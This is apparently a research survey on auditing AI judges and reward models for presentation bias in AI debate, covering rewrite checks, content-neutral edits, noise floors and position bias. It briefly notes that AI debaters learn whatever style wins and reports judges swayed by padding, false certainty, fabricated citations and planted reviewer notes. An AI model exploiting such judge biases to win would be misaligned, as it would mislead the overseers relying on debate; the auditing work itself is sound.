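As a safeguard, Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to judge the same pairs. If a rewrite has made an answer better, people should prefer it too. AI judges chose the more flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, but people did so only about half the time, so the flattering versions are unlikely to have been better. This safeguard is weaker for debates, because people may share the bias the auditor is looking for.

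An auditor can also leave the answers unchanged and replace the question. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which accepts that models can only approximate a true counterfactual, does this for part of its training data by pairing two existing answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer is then useful, so a reward model should score them equally, and any strong preference probably comes from style. The paper uses these pairs for training, but an auditor could use them as a test, with no risk of errors from rewriting. However, the two answers differ in many features at once, so the test can't identify which feature the judge responds to. A judge may also rely on style only because it has no other basis for choosing.

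### When the generated text is broken

RATE deals with rewrites that are slightly off. Sometimes the generated text is useless, and the results can still look convincing.

Ballı built a set of Turkish passages, each with a correct and a wrong answer written by DeepSeek, and asked AI judges to pick the answer that was faithful to the passage. GLM picked the correct one 64% of the time across 500 items (95% confidence interval 60% to 68%), compared with 96% on a well-known English set. The gap had also appeared in an earlier test with 50 items. Ballı then had Gemini write the answers instead. GLM's accuracy was 100% on Gemini's answers and 61% on DeepSeek's, which seemed to show that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular. Before this comparison, the gap had looked like a weakness in Turkish, because GLM's developers had trained it mostly on Chinese and English.

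Ballı finally read some of the answers. The program limited all output from DeepSeek to five tokens, whether it was judging or writing. That is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it cuts off a written answer after a few words. Of DeepSeek's wrong answers, 81% were the beginning of a phrase like "of course", 12% were identical to the correct answer, and the rest were other fragments. Gemini's answers came through a separate part of the program that had no such limit. When Ballı raised the limit and told the model to leave out introductory phrases, the average wrong answer grew from 2 words to 20, and GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's answers rose to 100%.

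The larger sample, the explanation and the change of writer had each made the false result more convincing. None of them could have exposed the fault, because all three tested the judges' verdicts without testing the texts.

Ballı argues that model-written test material generally has this weakness because it lacks what software engineers call a *test oracle*, a way of telling whether a program's output is correct. Edits made by a rule have one, since a program can apply the rule again and compare the results. To demonstrate this, Ballı wrote a rule that changed the first number in each of 50 sentences and made it silently skip 20 of them. A simple comparison of the sentences before and after caught all 20.

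The argument is sound for subtle faults, but this one was easier to catch than the argument implies. The same comparison would have caught the wrong answers that were identical to the correct ones, and a word count would have caught most of the others. A shift in meaning, like the one in the essay about self-driving cars, is much harder to detect automatically.

### Checking the rewrites

The cheapest precaution is to read some of the pairs before looking at any verdicts. Ballı recommends 15 to 20 for every combination of writer, language and prompt. If a share p of the pairs is faulty, the number an auditor must read to have a probability C of seeing at least one faulty pair is

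n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty pair, an auditor needs to check 13 pairs if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are, and 90 if 5% are. Checking 20 pairs is enough to reveal a broken program, but audits often look for effects of only a few percentage points. If presentation has no effect but 5% of the rewrites change the content, those rewrites alone could move the win rate by up to 5 points. An auditor who reports a shift of 6 points therefore needs good evidence that the share of faulty rewrites is well below 6%.

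Rewrites are not always reliable. *UNMASK* (2026), which tests text classifiers, used a model to screen its rewrites, and a human reviewer then checked 100 that had passed. The original label still applied to 94 of them, and the rewriter had properly removed the target feature from 98.

Software can check every pair for some faults. Shin and Sala rejected a rewrite if it changed any number, altered how many negations there were or added a web address. They also limited its length and required it to keep enough of the original's words. These checks can still miss changes in meaning. One restaurant reviewer loved the outside patio and bar area, but in a shortened version that passed every check, they were merely "nice". The judges had to guess how many stars the reviewer had given, so the rewrite had weakened the sentiment they were supposed to measure.

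Someone therefore has to compare the meanings of the versions. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for auditing AI judges, uses a separate model for this. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), human annotators check whether an edit affects the paper's soundness, is plausible and is as small as possible. For debates, a reviewer could list the claims in each version and how confidently the speaker makes them, then look for differences.

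The reviewer should also confirm that the style changed in the intended way. Reber and colleagues found that a request to change the sentiment of a neutral text could produce nonsense. For example, a question about folding clothes became one about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Something similar may happen when an auditor asks for a more confident version of a speech that already expresses complete confidence.

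An auditor who uses RATE should have the judge score the originals too. The difference in score between an original and its second rewrite, which are supposed to have the same style, shows how much the unwanted changes affect the score. In the example with typos, this difference was 5 points, more than the effect of polish. RATE's estimate can still be right when the difference is that large, but it then depends heavily on the method's assumptions.

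It also helps to make a second set of rewrites that change the wording but not the style. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of a model's answers changed. When they only paraphrased a sentence, 14.1% changed, so most of the first figure may reflect sensitivity to any rewording. They recommend paraphrases that alter about as much of the text as the edit being tested. In a debate audit, a plain paraphrase of the gardener speech would show how many verdicts change without any jargon. The auditor should still compare the direction of the changes, since jargon might change no more verdicts than a paraphrase does but change most of them in the same direction.

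The rewrites that fail these checks are unlikely to be a random sample. When Shin and Sala had a small Llama model rewrite whole research papers, the rewrites failed the check on numbers, so Shin and Sala had to use mechanical edits instead. In a debate audit, rewrites of speeches with many figures might fail most often, and the result would then apply mainly to speeches with few figures. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which alters facts in source passages to test AI judges, records the rewrites it rejects so that readers can see what kinds of example are missing.

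## Which changes leave the content the same

An auditor who compares two versions of a speech has to decide which differences matter. Many of the styles that auditors want to test fall somewhere between replacing "big" with "large", which hardly ever matters, and adding a witness, which almost always does. An auditor who treats a change as mere presentation when it gives the judge a good reason to reconsider will find bias in a judge that is working properly.

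### The ideal judge

Let p(x) be the probability that an ideal judge with the same task gives to one side being right after reading debate x, and let x′ be the altered debate. The change is *content-neutral* if p(x′) = p(x). Comparing probabilities is safer than comparing verdicts, because weak new evidence can change the probability without changing the verdict.

The ideal judge is more useful if it has the real judge's knowledge and reasoning ability but gives weight only to what bears on the question. A judge with unlimited reasoning ability could fill in any missing step of an argument, so deleting the steps wouldn't change its verdict. A proof cut down to its conclusion would then count as the same proof, even though explaining the steps is much of what a debater contributes.

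*Inside the Unfair Judge* uses a simpler definition, under which an edit leaves the content the same as long as the answer keeps its facts and logic. The two definitions give different results when an auditor adds something outside the answer. For example, one edit in that study appends a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. The answer keeps every fact and step, but a judge who believes the note has learned something about the answer's quality. Under the ideal-judge criterion, the note is neutral only if the judge has good reason to think it worthless as evidence.

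### Why the task matters

The same change can be neutral for one task but not for another. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) told AI judges to assess answers to scientific questions for relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations. Those instructions give a judge a reason to prefer clearer sentences and a tidier reference list, but a judge deciding which of two debaters is right has no such reason unless the untidiness hides something relevant.

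*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) pairs legal answers with versions that keep the conclusion but state it in heavier legal jargon. Eight reward models preferred the plain version in 61% to 87% of the pairs, and *HARVE* counts each of these preferences as a success. That is fair if the task is to find the more helpful answer, but if the task is to judge which answer gets the law right, both answers are correct, and a strong preference for plain English is residual sensitivity to presentation.

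Sometimes the task determines which way a verdict should move. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) added redundant text to one of two summaries. In one version of the test, they told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Padding makes a summary less concise, so an ideal judge should have moved away from the padded one. The five judges moved towards it by 9 to 14 percentage points, more than the 4 to 11 points with a plain prompt.

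An auditor therefore has to write down the question the judge has to answer before altering anything. For the remaining features below, that question is which debater is right, given the arguments.

### Can wording ever be free of meaning?

Some philosophers of language would doubt that any change of wording is neutral. Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners assume a speaker is trying to cooperate, which includes being clear, brief and orderly (the maxim of manner). When a speaker obviously breaks this maxim, listeners look for a reason. Grice imagined a reviewer who writes that a woman "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of a song instead of writing that she sang it. Both sentences could describe the same performance, but readers of the longer one will conclude that she sang badly.

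The jargon in the painting example has a similar problem. The speaker claims in the plain version that nobody forced the lock, but in the jargon version reports "no indicia of forced entry", which strictly means only that there were no signs of it. A careful listener may wonder why the speaker chose the weaker claim.

The objection shows that perfect synonyms are rare, but an audit only needs changes that make no difference to one stated question. Grice's long-winded reviewer tells readers something about how well the woman sang but nothing about which song she chose, so the wording is neutral for a question about the song. Likewise, a formal register may make a debater sound stuffy without making the gardener any more or less likely to be the thief. The guarded phrase about the lock is different because it bears on who could have got in.

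A harder version of the objection is that style can be evidence about the writer. People who write carelessly may also think carelessly, so a judge with little else to go on might reasonably trust the more careful writer. The auditor can exclude such inferences by telling the judge to assess the argument and ignore its author. There is good reason to do this in AI debate, where both debaters may be copies of one model and each has learned to write in whatever way wins, so a careful style is poor evidence of careful thinking.

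### Length

A longer speech may repeat its points, illustrate them or add to them. Saying twice that the gardener had the only key adds no new reason, so repetition is neutral unless the task rewards brevity.

Examples are harder to classify because some also add evidence. "A cleaner, for instance, would have had to borrow his key" illustrates the point, so it helps only a judge who hadn't understood it. "A vase vanished from the same locked room last spring" is new evidence, which isn't a neutral change, since a debater with an extra relevant fact should win more often. A model asked to "add an example" could write either one.

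*Judging the Judges* compared lengthening an answer with cutting one. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded one that was supposed to elaborate without adding facts. The two versions averaged 64 and 178 words. The study treats a tie as the right verdict and scores each judge by the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. For another 25 questions, the study cut full answers at the end of a sentence, from about 485 words to about 182, so the longer answer was more complete.

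| Judge | Expanded answers: chose longer minus chose shorter | Cut answers: chose the complete one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +44 points | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −4 points | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | 100% |

The cut answers alone can't be used to test for length bias, because a judge that always chose the longer text would score 100%. They serve as a positive control for the expanded answers. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 detected missing content but did not reward elaboration, which is the desired result. However, Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance.

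The expanded answers may not be entirely neutral either. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the expansion was shorter than the original, which suggests that the writer followed its instructions loosely. This doesn't reverse the result, because the score uses the actual lengths. Also, 114 extra words of elaboration probably include some explanation that a reader could use.

Asking people which answer they prefer doesn't settle how much length should count. Hou and colleagues analysed researchers' choices between AI-written answers, separating the effect of length from that of unique content, meaning content the rival answer lacked. In 12,249 comparisons from the SciArena collection, one standard deviation of extra length lowered an answer's chance of winning by 1.2 points, a drop that may be random, while one standard deviation of extra unique content raised it by 4.2 points. In 169 comparisons from a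 second collection, ResearchQA, the same increase in length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points, and unique content had no clear effect. The study measured unique content with a similarity score calculated by a language model, so content may still explain part of the 21.4-point increase.

### Tone

Politeness to an opponent leaves the content the same, and so does most emotional wording. Calling the theft heartbreaking, for example, adds no information about who did it. But an emotional rewrite can add facts, such as a grudge held by the gardener, and then it changes the content as well as the tone.

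Adding or removing a hedge changes the content, because "probably" tells the judge how sure the speaker is. The best-known research on hedging comes from the courtroom. *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting* (Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr, 1978) started from observations of real trials. Witnesses with little social power tended to use hedges ("sort of"), hesitations ("uh"), intensifiers ("very") and statements that sounded like questions. The researchers called this style powerless and the more direct style of high-status witnesses powerful. They then prepared the same testimony in both styles for students in a mock trial to hear or read. The students found both male and female witnesses more credible and more attractive in the powerful style.

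The students were arguably right to trust hedged testimony less, even though the facts in it were the same, because how sure a witness sounds is some evidence of how well she remembers. "I think he had a key" is weaker testimony than "he had a key". An extra "very" or "uh" should matter much less. The powerless version combined all these features, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost credibility was due to bias.

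A debater's own hesitation matters little, because debaters are usually not witnesses and the judge can often inspect the evidence they argue from. A hedge on a claim still matters, because if the records show only that the gardener probably had the only key, a speech that leaves out "probably" is less accurate.

Liu, Bo and colleagues tested this change. Two lawyers wrote or revised correct answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. For 100 of the answers, GPT-5-mini then removed words such as "likely" and "generally" and presented the conclusions as certain. The two versions were almost equal in length, and law students working under the lawyers reviewed the pairs. The eight reward models preferred the properly hedged answer in 21% to 77% of the test pairs, depending on the model, and two of them preferred the falsely certain answer more often than not.

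An auditor who treated those edits as only a change of tone would have drawn the opposite conclusion about what a good judge should do. Tapwal and colleagues come close to this in another test. They rewrote one of two summaries to sound more assertive, aiming to leave its facts unchanged, and counted any shift towards it as a failure. With a plain prompt, the judges shifted by 4 to 11 points. Shifting towards an overconfident summary is certainly a mistake, but the test would not penalise a judge whose preference stayed the same, even where the source document was tentative and the assertive wording made the summary inaccurate. The rewrite preserves the content only where the source document expresses as much certainty as the new wording.

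To test confident delivery by itself, an auditor can keep the hedges and change the words around them. "Let me be absolutely clear: the gardener probably had the only key" sounds more forceful than the original but claims no more about the key.

### Formatting

Bold type, coloured headings and emoji decorate an argument without making it easier to check. Numbered steps may decorate it and also make it easier to check. If step 4 comes straight after step 2, a judge will notice that something is missing, while the same gap is harder to spot in a paragraph of prose. The ideal judge has only the real judge's abilities, so numbering can help it too.

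*Judging the Judges* tested whether AI judges prefer Markdown because it helps. The judges compared the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, in both orders. For 30 of the pairs, the paper's author and a volunteer also chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose Markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama-3.3-70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama was less moderate than its 73% suggests, because it chose prose only 3% of the time and chose neither version in the remaining cases.

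Bharadwaj and colleagues also used a comparison with people as a safeguard, but the evidence here is slim. One annotator chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. A study's author also knows what effect is being tested, and annotators can't be blinded to formatting. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points, so the true figure could be close to Llama's but is unlikely to be close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

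The average may also hide differences between subjects. In the full set of 50 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for mathematics and had no preference in creative writing. Most of the other judges also preferred Markdown more for technical and factual answers than for stories. The paper suggests the judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions. Thirty pairs spread over several subjects are too few to show whether people respond the same way.

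Testing whether a layout makes the judge more accurate is better than testing whether the judge prefers it. If numbered steps help a judge check an argument, they should help the side that is right and hurt the side that is wrong, because errors become easier to see. If the judge just likes how they look, both sides should gain. An auditor can tell which is happening by giving the numbered layout to each side in turn.

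### Citations

A citation to a real source that supports a claim gives an ideal judge a reason to believe the claim. An invented source gives no such reason, and a judge who discovers the invention should trust the speaker less. Citing a real but irrelevant source changes only the presentation, provided the judge can tell that it is irrelevant.

Whether the judge can tell depends on whether it can open the sources. In both collections that Hou and colleagues studied, the human judges could open them, but the four AI judges could not. People preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources but contained fewer citations. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with a gain of 1.8 points, and an increase of one standard deviation in citations was associated with a loss of 3.5. The AI judges rewarded variety more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, and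 only two of the four clearly marked down answers with many citations. These figures are correlations, and answers with many citations may differ from others in ways the analysis didn't capture.

In a more direct test from the same study, Hou and colleagues altered only the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. Scrambling the words in the titles, or replacing the years with future dates or wrong past ones, made every AI judge 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the answer. Swapping the web links between references reduced that likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points.

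The judges had instructions to consider citations, so these changes weren't neutral, and some penalty was justified. But the sizes of the penalties are odd. A wrong past year lowered preference more than a future year, even though a future publication date is impossible. Swapped links, which lead to the wrong source, had the smallest effect. The judges seem to have reacted more to how a reference looks than to whether it works, perhaps inevitably, since they can't open it.

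Reward models vary greatly in how they handle invented sources. Liu, Bo and colleagues had a model add fabricated court cases, with realistic names and dates, to correct legal answers. The eight reward models preferred the answer without the fabricated cases in 34% to 98% of pairs, depending on the model. For extra citations that gave the answer no real support, the range was 46% to 96%.

A judge that can't look up a case can't reliably recognise a fabricated one, and it may be reasonable for it to give a plausible citation a little credit. An audit with fake citations therefore tests the judge's knowledge as well as its susceptibility to style. To isolate style, the auditor needs to give the judge access to the sources or tell it not to count any source it can't check.

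### Spelling and punctuation

A misspelled word usually keeps its meaning, so light spelling noise changes little besides presentation. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, the judges could match each of 3,822 responses to one of two people or to neither. At the 30% setting, the closest to ordinary user-written text, typos changed 1.2% of verdicts for Gemma-4-12B, 1.7% for GPT-5.4, 4.0% for Qwen3-8B and 10.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing punctuation at the same setting changed between 0.7% and 4.3% of verdicts.

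Llama changed 240 verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people, which the study counts as a false finding of bias, and changed only 2 the other way. GPT-5.4 changed 30 from "neither" to a person and 24 the other way. The paper's explanation is that a judge has to take in the whole passage to reach "neither", while a surviving fragment can be enough to prompt a choice.

Two results suggest that most of the misspelled passages kept their meaning. Gemma read the same passages and kept nearly 99% of its verdicts, so most of the information must still have been there. And if typos had made a passage unreadable, an ideal judge would have switched to "neither", but Llama moved away from that answer. A few passages probably did change meaning, because a typo in "don't" or "no" can hide a denial and leave only the name of the person it was about. The judges may also have been matching misspelled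 names to the options, which has little to do with how they read an argument.

### Checking that a change is neutral

These examples leave many borderline cases, which intuition can't reliably settle. An auditor can check a set of altered texts in three main ways, each of which misses different problems.

Human ratings are the most common way to check that a change has kept the content the same. For *Inside the Unfair Judge*, six computer science graduate students compared 500 rewritten answers with the originals. A model had made 250 of them wordier or terser and changed the tone of the other 250. The students rated factual consistency, logical coherence, completeness and overall quality on five-point scales, where 3 meant equivalent to the original. The paper reports no significant loss of quality.

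Three of those four questions are about content, which is better than asking raters only which version they prefer. A rater who likes a confident tone may rate the confident version higher overall and still notice that it dropped a fact. Raters should not know which version is the original, since they may assume that an edited text is worse. But finding no significant average difference doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent. A few rewrites that improved an answer could offset a few that damaged it, and either kind could change a verdict. The check also left out the edits that insert academic-looking citations, on the grounds that the original prose stayed the same, but those edits seem the most likely to give a judge a new reason.

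Comparing two versions claim by claim takes longer than rating their overall equivalence, but it catches specific faults that an overall rating could easily miss. The reviewer checks whether each difference in what the versions assert bears on the question. In the gardener speech, the jargon version claims more about access and less about the lock. Both differences bear on who could have entered, so the reviewer should send the rewrite back.

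A list of claims doesn't record which claim supports which, so a rewrite that replaces "because" with "and" may pass even though it has removed an inference. The list also leaves out the kind of meaning Grice described, which a speaker suggests without asserting. Liu, Bo and colleagues asked their legal reviewers broader questions, including whether each pair differed only in the intended way, and had them accept, revise or reject the pair. Debates on specialised subjects probably need reviewers with expertise in the subject, because a layperson won't know which caveats matter.

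The third approach changes only what surrounds the argument, as Shin and Sala's templates did. Tapwal and colleagues had one model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then told the judges that one came from a language model and the other from an older summarising program. They compared verdicts with no labels, with these labels, with the labels swapped, and with an impressive but meaningless badge. They also had the judges compare one summary, under different labels, with a fixed opponent.

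In one test, the judges gave verdicts on texts with false labels, then judged again after receiving the supposedly true labels. With a plain prompt, the five judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. When they had to write notes quoting the texts and then base their scores on the notes alone, they changed 5% to 22%. The plain-prompt rates are high, but a judge may treat a correction as a hint to revise. All five judges were small open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

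A simple preference for one label doesn't explain every result. With a plain prompt and the labels in their first arrangement, all the movement in verdicts was toward the side the labels favoured. If the labels alone had caused this, swapping them should have moved verdicts the other way, but almost none of the movement was in that direction.

A label can also be evidence of quality. A judge who knows that one program writes better summaries than another has some reason to favour its work. The same may be true of the notes added to answers in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. Llama-3.1-8B gave unaltered answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. Notes reporting that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the average to 4.28, which might be reasonable deference. Yet notes reporting that most reviewers liked it also lowered the average, to 5.38. Deference can't explain that, but suspicion of an obvious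 attempt at influence might. A statement that the answer had been "carefully revised" raised the average to 6.61, and it is hard to think of a good reason for so large an increase.

Tests with outside cues can't replace the other two checks, because a judge that ignores labels may still favor answers that are longer or sound more confident. They are most useful as a first test. If a meaningless badge changes the verdict, the auditor has found a bias without having to show that a rewrite kept the content the same.

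The table sorts the common alterations for a judge deciding which debater is right. Several rows would change for a different question, such as which answer is more pleasant to read.

| Alteration | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a point | Neutral | It adds no claim or reason |
| Politeness, or emotional wording without new facts | Neutral | It has no bearing on who is right |
| Bold type, emoji and other decoration | Neutral | It doesn't help the judge check anything |
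| A few typos in ordinary words | Neutral | The words remain recognisable |
| A meaningless badge | Neutral | It carries no information about the argument |
| Added examples | Conditional | They may only illustrate a claim, or may be new evidence for it |
| Elaboration | Conditional | It may be filler, or may explain a step the judge had missed |
| Jargon | Conditional | The technical term may claim more or less than the plain one |
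| Forceful delivery or hesitation | Conditional | It is some evidence when a witness speaks from memory, and very little when a debater argues from shared evidence |
| Headings and numbered steps | Conditional | They may help the judge find errors |
| Citations the judge can't open | Conditional | Their value depends on how likely they are to be real and relevant |
| Heavy typos or missing punctuation | Conditional | They may damage names, numbers or a "not" |
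| Labels naming the author, or reports of other people's opinions | Conditional | They are evidence if the judge has reason to believe them |
| Added evidence or reasons | Not neutral | An ideal judge should give them weight |
| Cutting part of the argument | Not neutral | The judge loses claims or reasons |
| Removing or adding a hedge on a claim | Not neutral | It changes how certain the claim is |
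| Real citations that support a claim and that the judge can open | Not neutral | They let the judge verify it |
| Invented citations that the judge can check | Not neutral | They are false, and count against the speaker |

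## Separating presentation effects from noise and position preference

When a rewrite passes every neutrality check and the judge's verdict still changes, the new style may be responsible, but the verdict might also have changed if the judge had read the original speech again. To find out how much the style contributed, the auditor has to measure how often verdicts change when the judge rereads the same speech.

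### Why verdicts change when nothing relevant has

An AI judge draws each word of its answer from a set of probabilities, so it can reach different verdicts on the same debate. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at 0 the model should always take the most probable word. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

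Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much verdicts still vary at temperature 0 by running four judges ten times on identical comparisons through Google's cloud service. Depending on the judge and the test set, two runs disagreed on between 0.13% of comparisons (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 9.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The likely cause is tiny rounding differences that depend on what else the servers are processing, though Ayyagari didn't test this. An audit counts these changes as flips, so if a judge changes 5% of its verdicts on identical text, a rewrite with no effect will still appear to have a flip rate of about 5%. The flip rate on identical text is the judge's *noise floor*.

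Answer order can also decide a verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, swapping the order of the two answers left only 64.8% of verdicts unchanged. The judges chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. The remaining 16% presumably involved a tie in one of the two orders.

Shuffling the sides separately for the original debate and the restyled one inflates the flip rate, because half of the pairs then differ in order as well as style. If swapping the sides changes 30% of a judge's verdicts, the shuffling alone produces a flip rate of 15%. Keeping the order fixed prevents this inflation but can hide a real problem, because a judge that always picks the first speaker will never change its verdict, whatever the style.

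Keeping the order fixed can also distort the net verdict shift. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with human judges, the restyled side won 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. An auditor who always put that side first could have mistaken the advantage of speaking first for a 17-point effect of style, while one who always put it second would have found no effect.

Close debates worsen both noise and position preference, especially if the judge has to name a winner. A judge that sees no difference between two speeches must then pick one at random or fall back on a habit, such as choosing the first. Suppose 20 of 100 debates are evenly matched, and the judge picks at random in those but always gives the same verdict in the rest. Two readings will disagree on about 10 debates, even if the speeches are unchanged.

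Forced choices also hide how many debates were even. A side that wins 60% of verdicts may have had the better case in 60% of debates, or it may have had the better case in 20% and won half of the other 80%, which were even. *BayesJudge* (2026), which presents a statistical method for assessing human and AI judgments, proves that forced choices alone can't distinguish such possibilities.

Equal scores don't reliably show that a debate is even. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a GPT-5 judge that used only about 20 different scores on a 100-point scale. The judge gave equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs where a reference standard ranked one higher. When it compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked the higher-ranked one 78.5% of the time.

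### Repeating, swapping and duplicating

An auditor can measure these effects with three controls:

1. Give the judge exactly the same debate again, in a new session with the same settings, and count how often the verdict changes.
2. Swap the two sides and judge the debate again, recording which side won and not which slot.
3. Put the same speech in both slots, allow the judge to declare a tie, and count how often it names a winner.

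The judge has to evaluate the input anew on each repeat. Some services cache recent answers and return them for identical requests, which makes a judge look more stable than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) therefore disabled caching in *Reliability without Validity*, and they recommend at least three runs. The auditor should also count unreadable verdicts separately. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of one judge's replies contained no usable verdict, mostly because they hit a length limit.

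Repeating identical text may set the noise floor too low, because every rewrite changes the text. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google by adding a string of 64 random characters to their instructions. All nine changed their verdicts more often than they did on identical input. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 5.3% to 9.9%. This is another reason to test the judge on plain paraphrases as well as exact repeats.

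Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal a preference for one slot, because the preference affects every repeat in the same way. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small judges on their own hardware. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 of them, depending on the judge. Norman and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 3 8B. Its repeat reliability was 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but its share of verdicts for the first slot was 19 percentage points away from 50%.

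An auditor who has verdicts in both orders can separate the judge's preference for a side from its preference for a speaking position. Suppose one side wins 80% of the time when it speaks first and 50% when it speaks second. In log-odds these are 1.39 and 0. The average, 0.69, measures how strongly the judge favours that side and corresponds to a win rate of 67%. Half the difference, also 0.69, is the advantage of speaking first. *BayesJudge* proves that this separation works with both orders and fails with only one. The proof assumes that a judge's position bias is the same for every item, which may not be true. In *PRIMEAPE* the bias was over three times as strong when judges assessed relevance as when they assessed naturalness.

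Averaging a judge's verdicts over both answer orders, without checking them separately, can make a position preference look like indecision. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examines cases in which four readings, two in each order, split two against two. A judge that picks whichever answer appears first all four times can produce this split.

Swapping is harder in a debate than in a comparison of two separate answers. If the second speaker replies to the first, reversing the speeches puts the reply before the argument it answers. The auditor can swap speeches that the debaters wrote simultaneously. For other debates, the auditor may have to generate new speeches with the speaking order reversed, which also changes the content. A practical alternative is to balance speaking order across the audit, as Liu and colleagues did, and keep it the same within each counterfactual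 pair.

When a judge compares two identical texts, their content gives it no reason to prefer either one. *Judging the Judges* includes such pairs and scores position bias as the share of verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second. A judge that picks winners at random would score about zero on this measure, so the auditor should also report how often the judge fails to declare a tie.

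### What subtracting the noise floor leaves

Suppose restyling changes 26% of verdicts and repeating the original changes 16%. The 10-point difference shows that verdicts changed more often after restyling than after repetition, but it can be far from the share of verdicts that style changed.

For a single debate, let *p* be the probability that the judge picks a given side when its speech is in the original style, and *q* the probability after restyling. If each reading is independent, two readings of the original disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A reading of the original and a reading of the restyled version disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the first from the second gives

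(*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

The difference *q* − *p* is the effect of style multiplied by a number that depends on how close the original debate was.

| Chance of winning, original | Chance of winning, restyled | Flip rate on repeating the original | Flip rate after restyling | Excess | Real change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20 points | +20 points |
| 20% | 40% | 32% | 44% | 12 points | +20 points |
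| 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | +40 points |
| 80% | 90% | 32% | 26% | −6 points | +10 points |

The subtraction gives the right answer in the first row, where the judge always gives the same verdict on the original. In the third row, restyling raises the win rate by 40 points, so it must change the verdict in at least 40 of every 100 readings. Yet the excess is zero, because the verdict already changes half the time between repeated readings of the original. In the last row, the excess is negative because the restyled speech wins more reliably than the original.

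If the auditor also repeats the restyled version and subtracts the average of the two repeat rates, the excess becomes (*q* − *p*)², which is never negative. A 40-point effect still appears as 16 points.

The auditor must also count changes the same way in both rates before subtracting one from the other. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged one of Ayyagari's test sets, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons, but 12.5% of comparisons changed at least once in ten runs. If restyling changed 10% of verdicts in a single new reading, subtracting the first figure would leave about 5 points, while subtracting the second would give a negative number. In *Jagged Judges*, five of the nine models appear to have changed fewer verdicts after an order swap than on identical repeats. The swap is unlikely to have made them steadier. It involved one comparison per item, while the repeats involved ten, and one of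 the paper's tables counts any change among the ten.

The net verdict shift avoids most of these difficulties because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel. In Ayyagari's study, individual verdicts changed between runs, but no model's overall win or loss against the baseline reversed for any judge.

But real effects in opposite directions also cancel, as in the earlier jargon example. The auditor can detect them by having the judge read both versions of each debate several times in each order, then comparing the two versions' win rates for each debate. With five readings of each version in each order, 100 debates require 2,000 verdicts. A significance test can then check whether the differences between debates are larger than chance would produce.

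### False preferences between identical texts

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses "dark current" to mean a judge's preference between two identical texts. The term comes from engineering, where it refers to the faint reading a light sensor gives even in total darkness.

In the paper's controlled experiment, three AI judges each made 40 comparisons between identical ordinary texts, 40 between empty texts and 40 between texts containing only spaces. All three declared a tie in every comparison of ordinary texts, but Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in all 80 comparisons of blank texts. Pooling Llama's results gives a false-preference rate of 67%, the figure given in an earlier version of the paper. That rate suggests Llama cannot recognise equal answers, but it failed to do so only when the texts were blank.

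Larger tests on answers from a public collection, RewardBench 2, also found few false preferences. Two Qwen judges named no winners in 102 comparisons of identical answers, under either of two prompts. When two more judges later repeated the test, gpt-oss-120b named a winner twice under one prompt, and there were no other false preferences. In a further test with 485 different answers, another Qwen judge had none under either prompt. By the study's calculations, zero in 102 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%, and zero in 485 with up to 0.6%.

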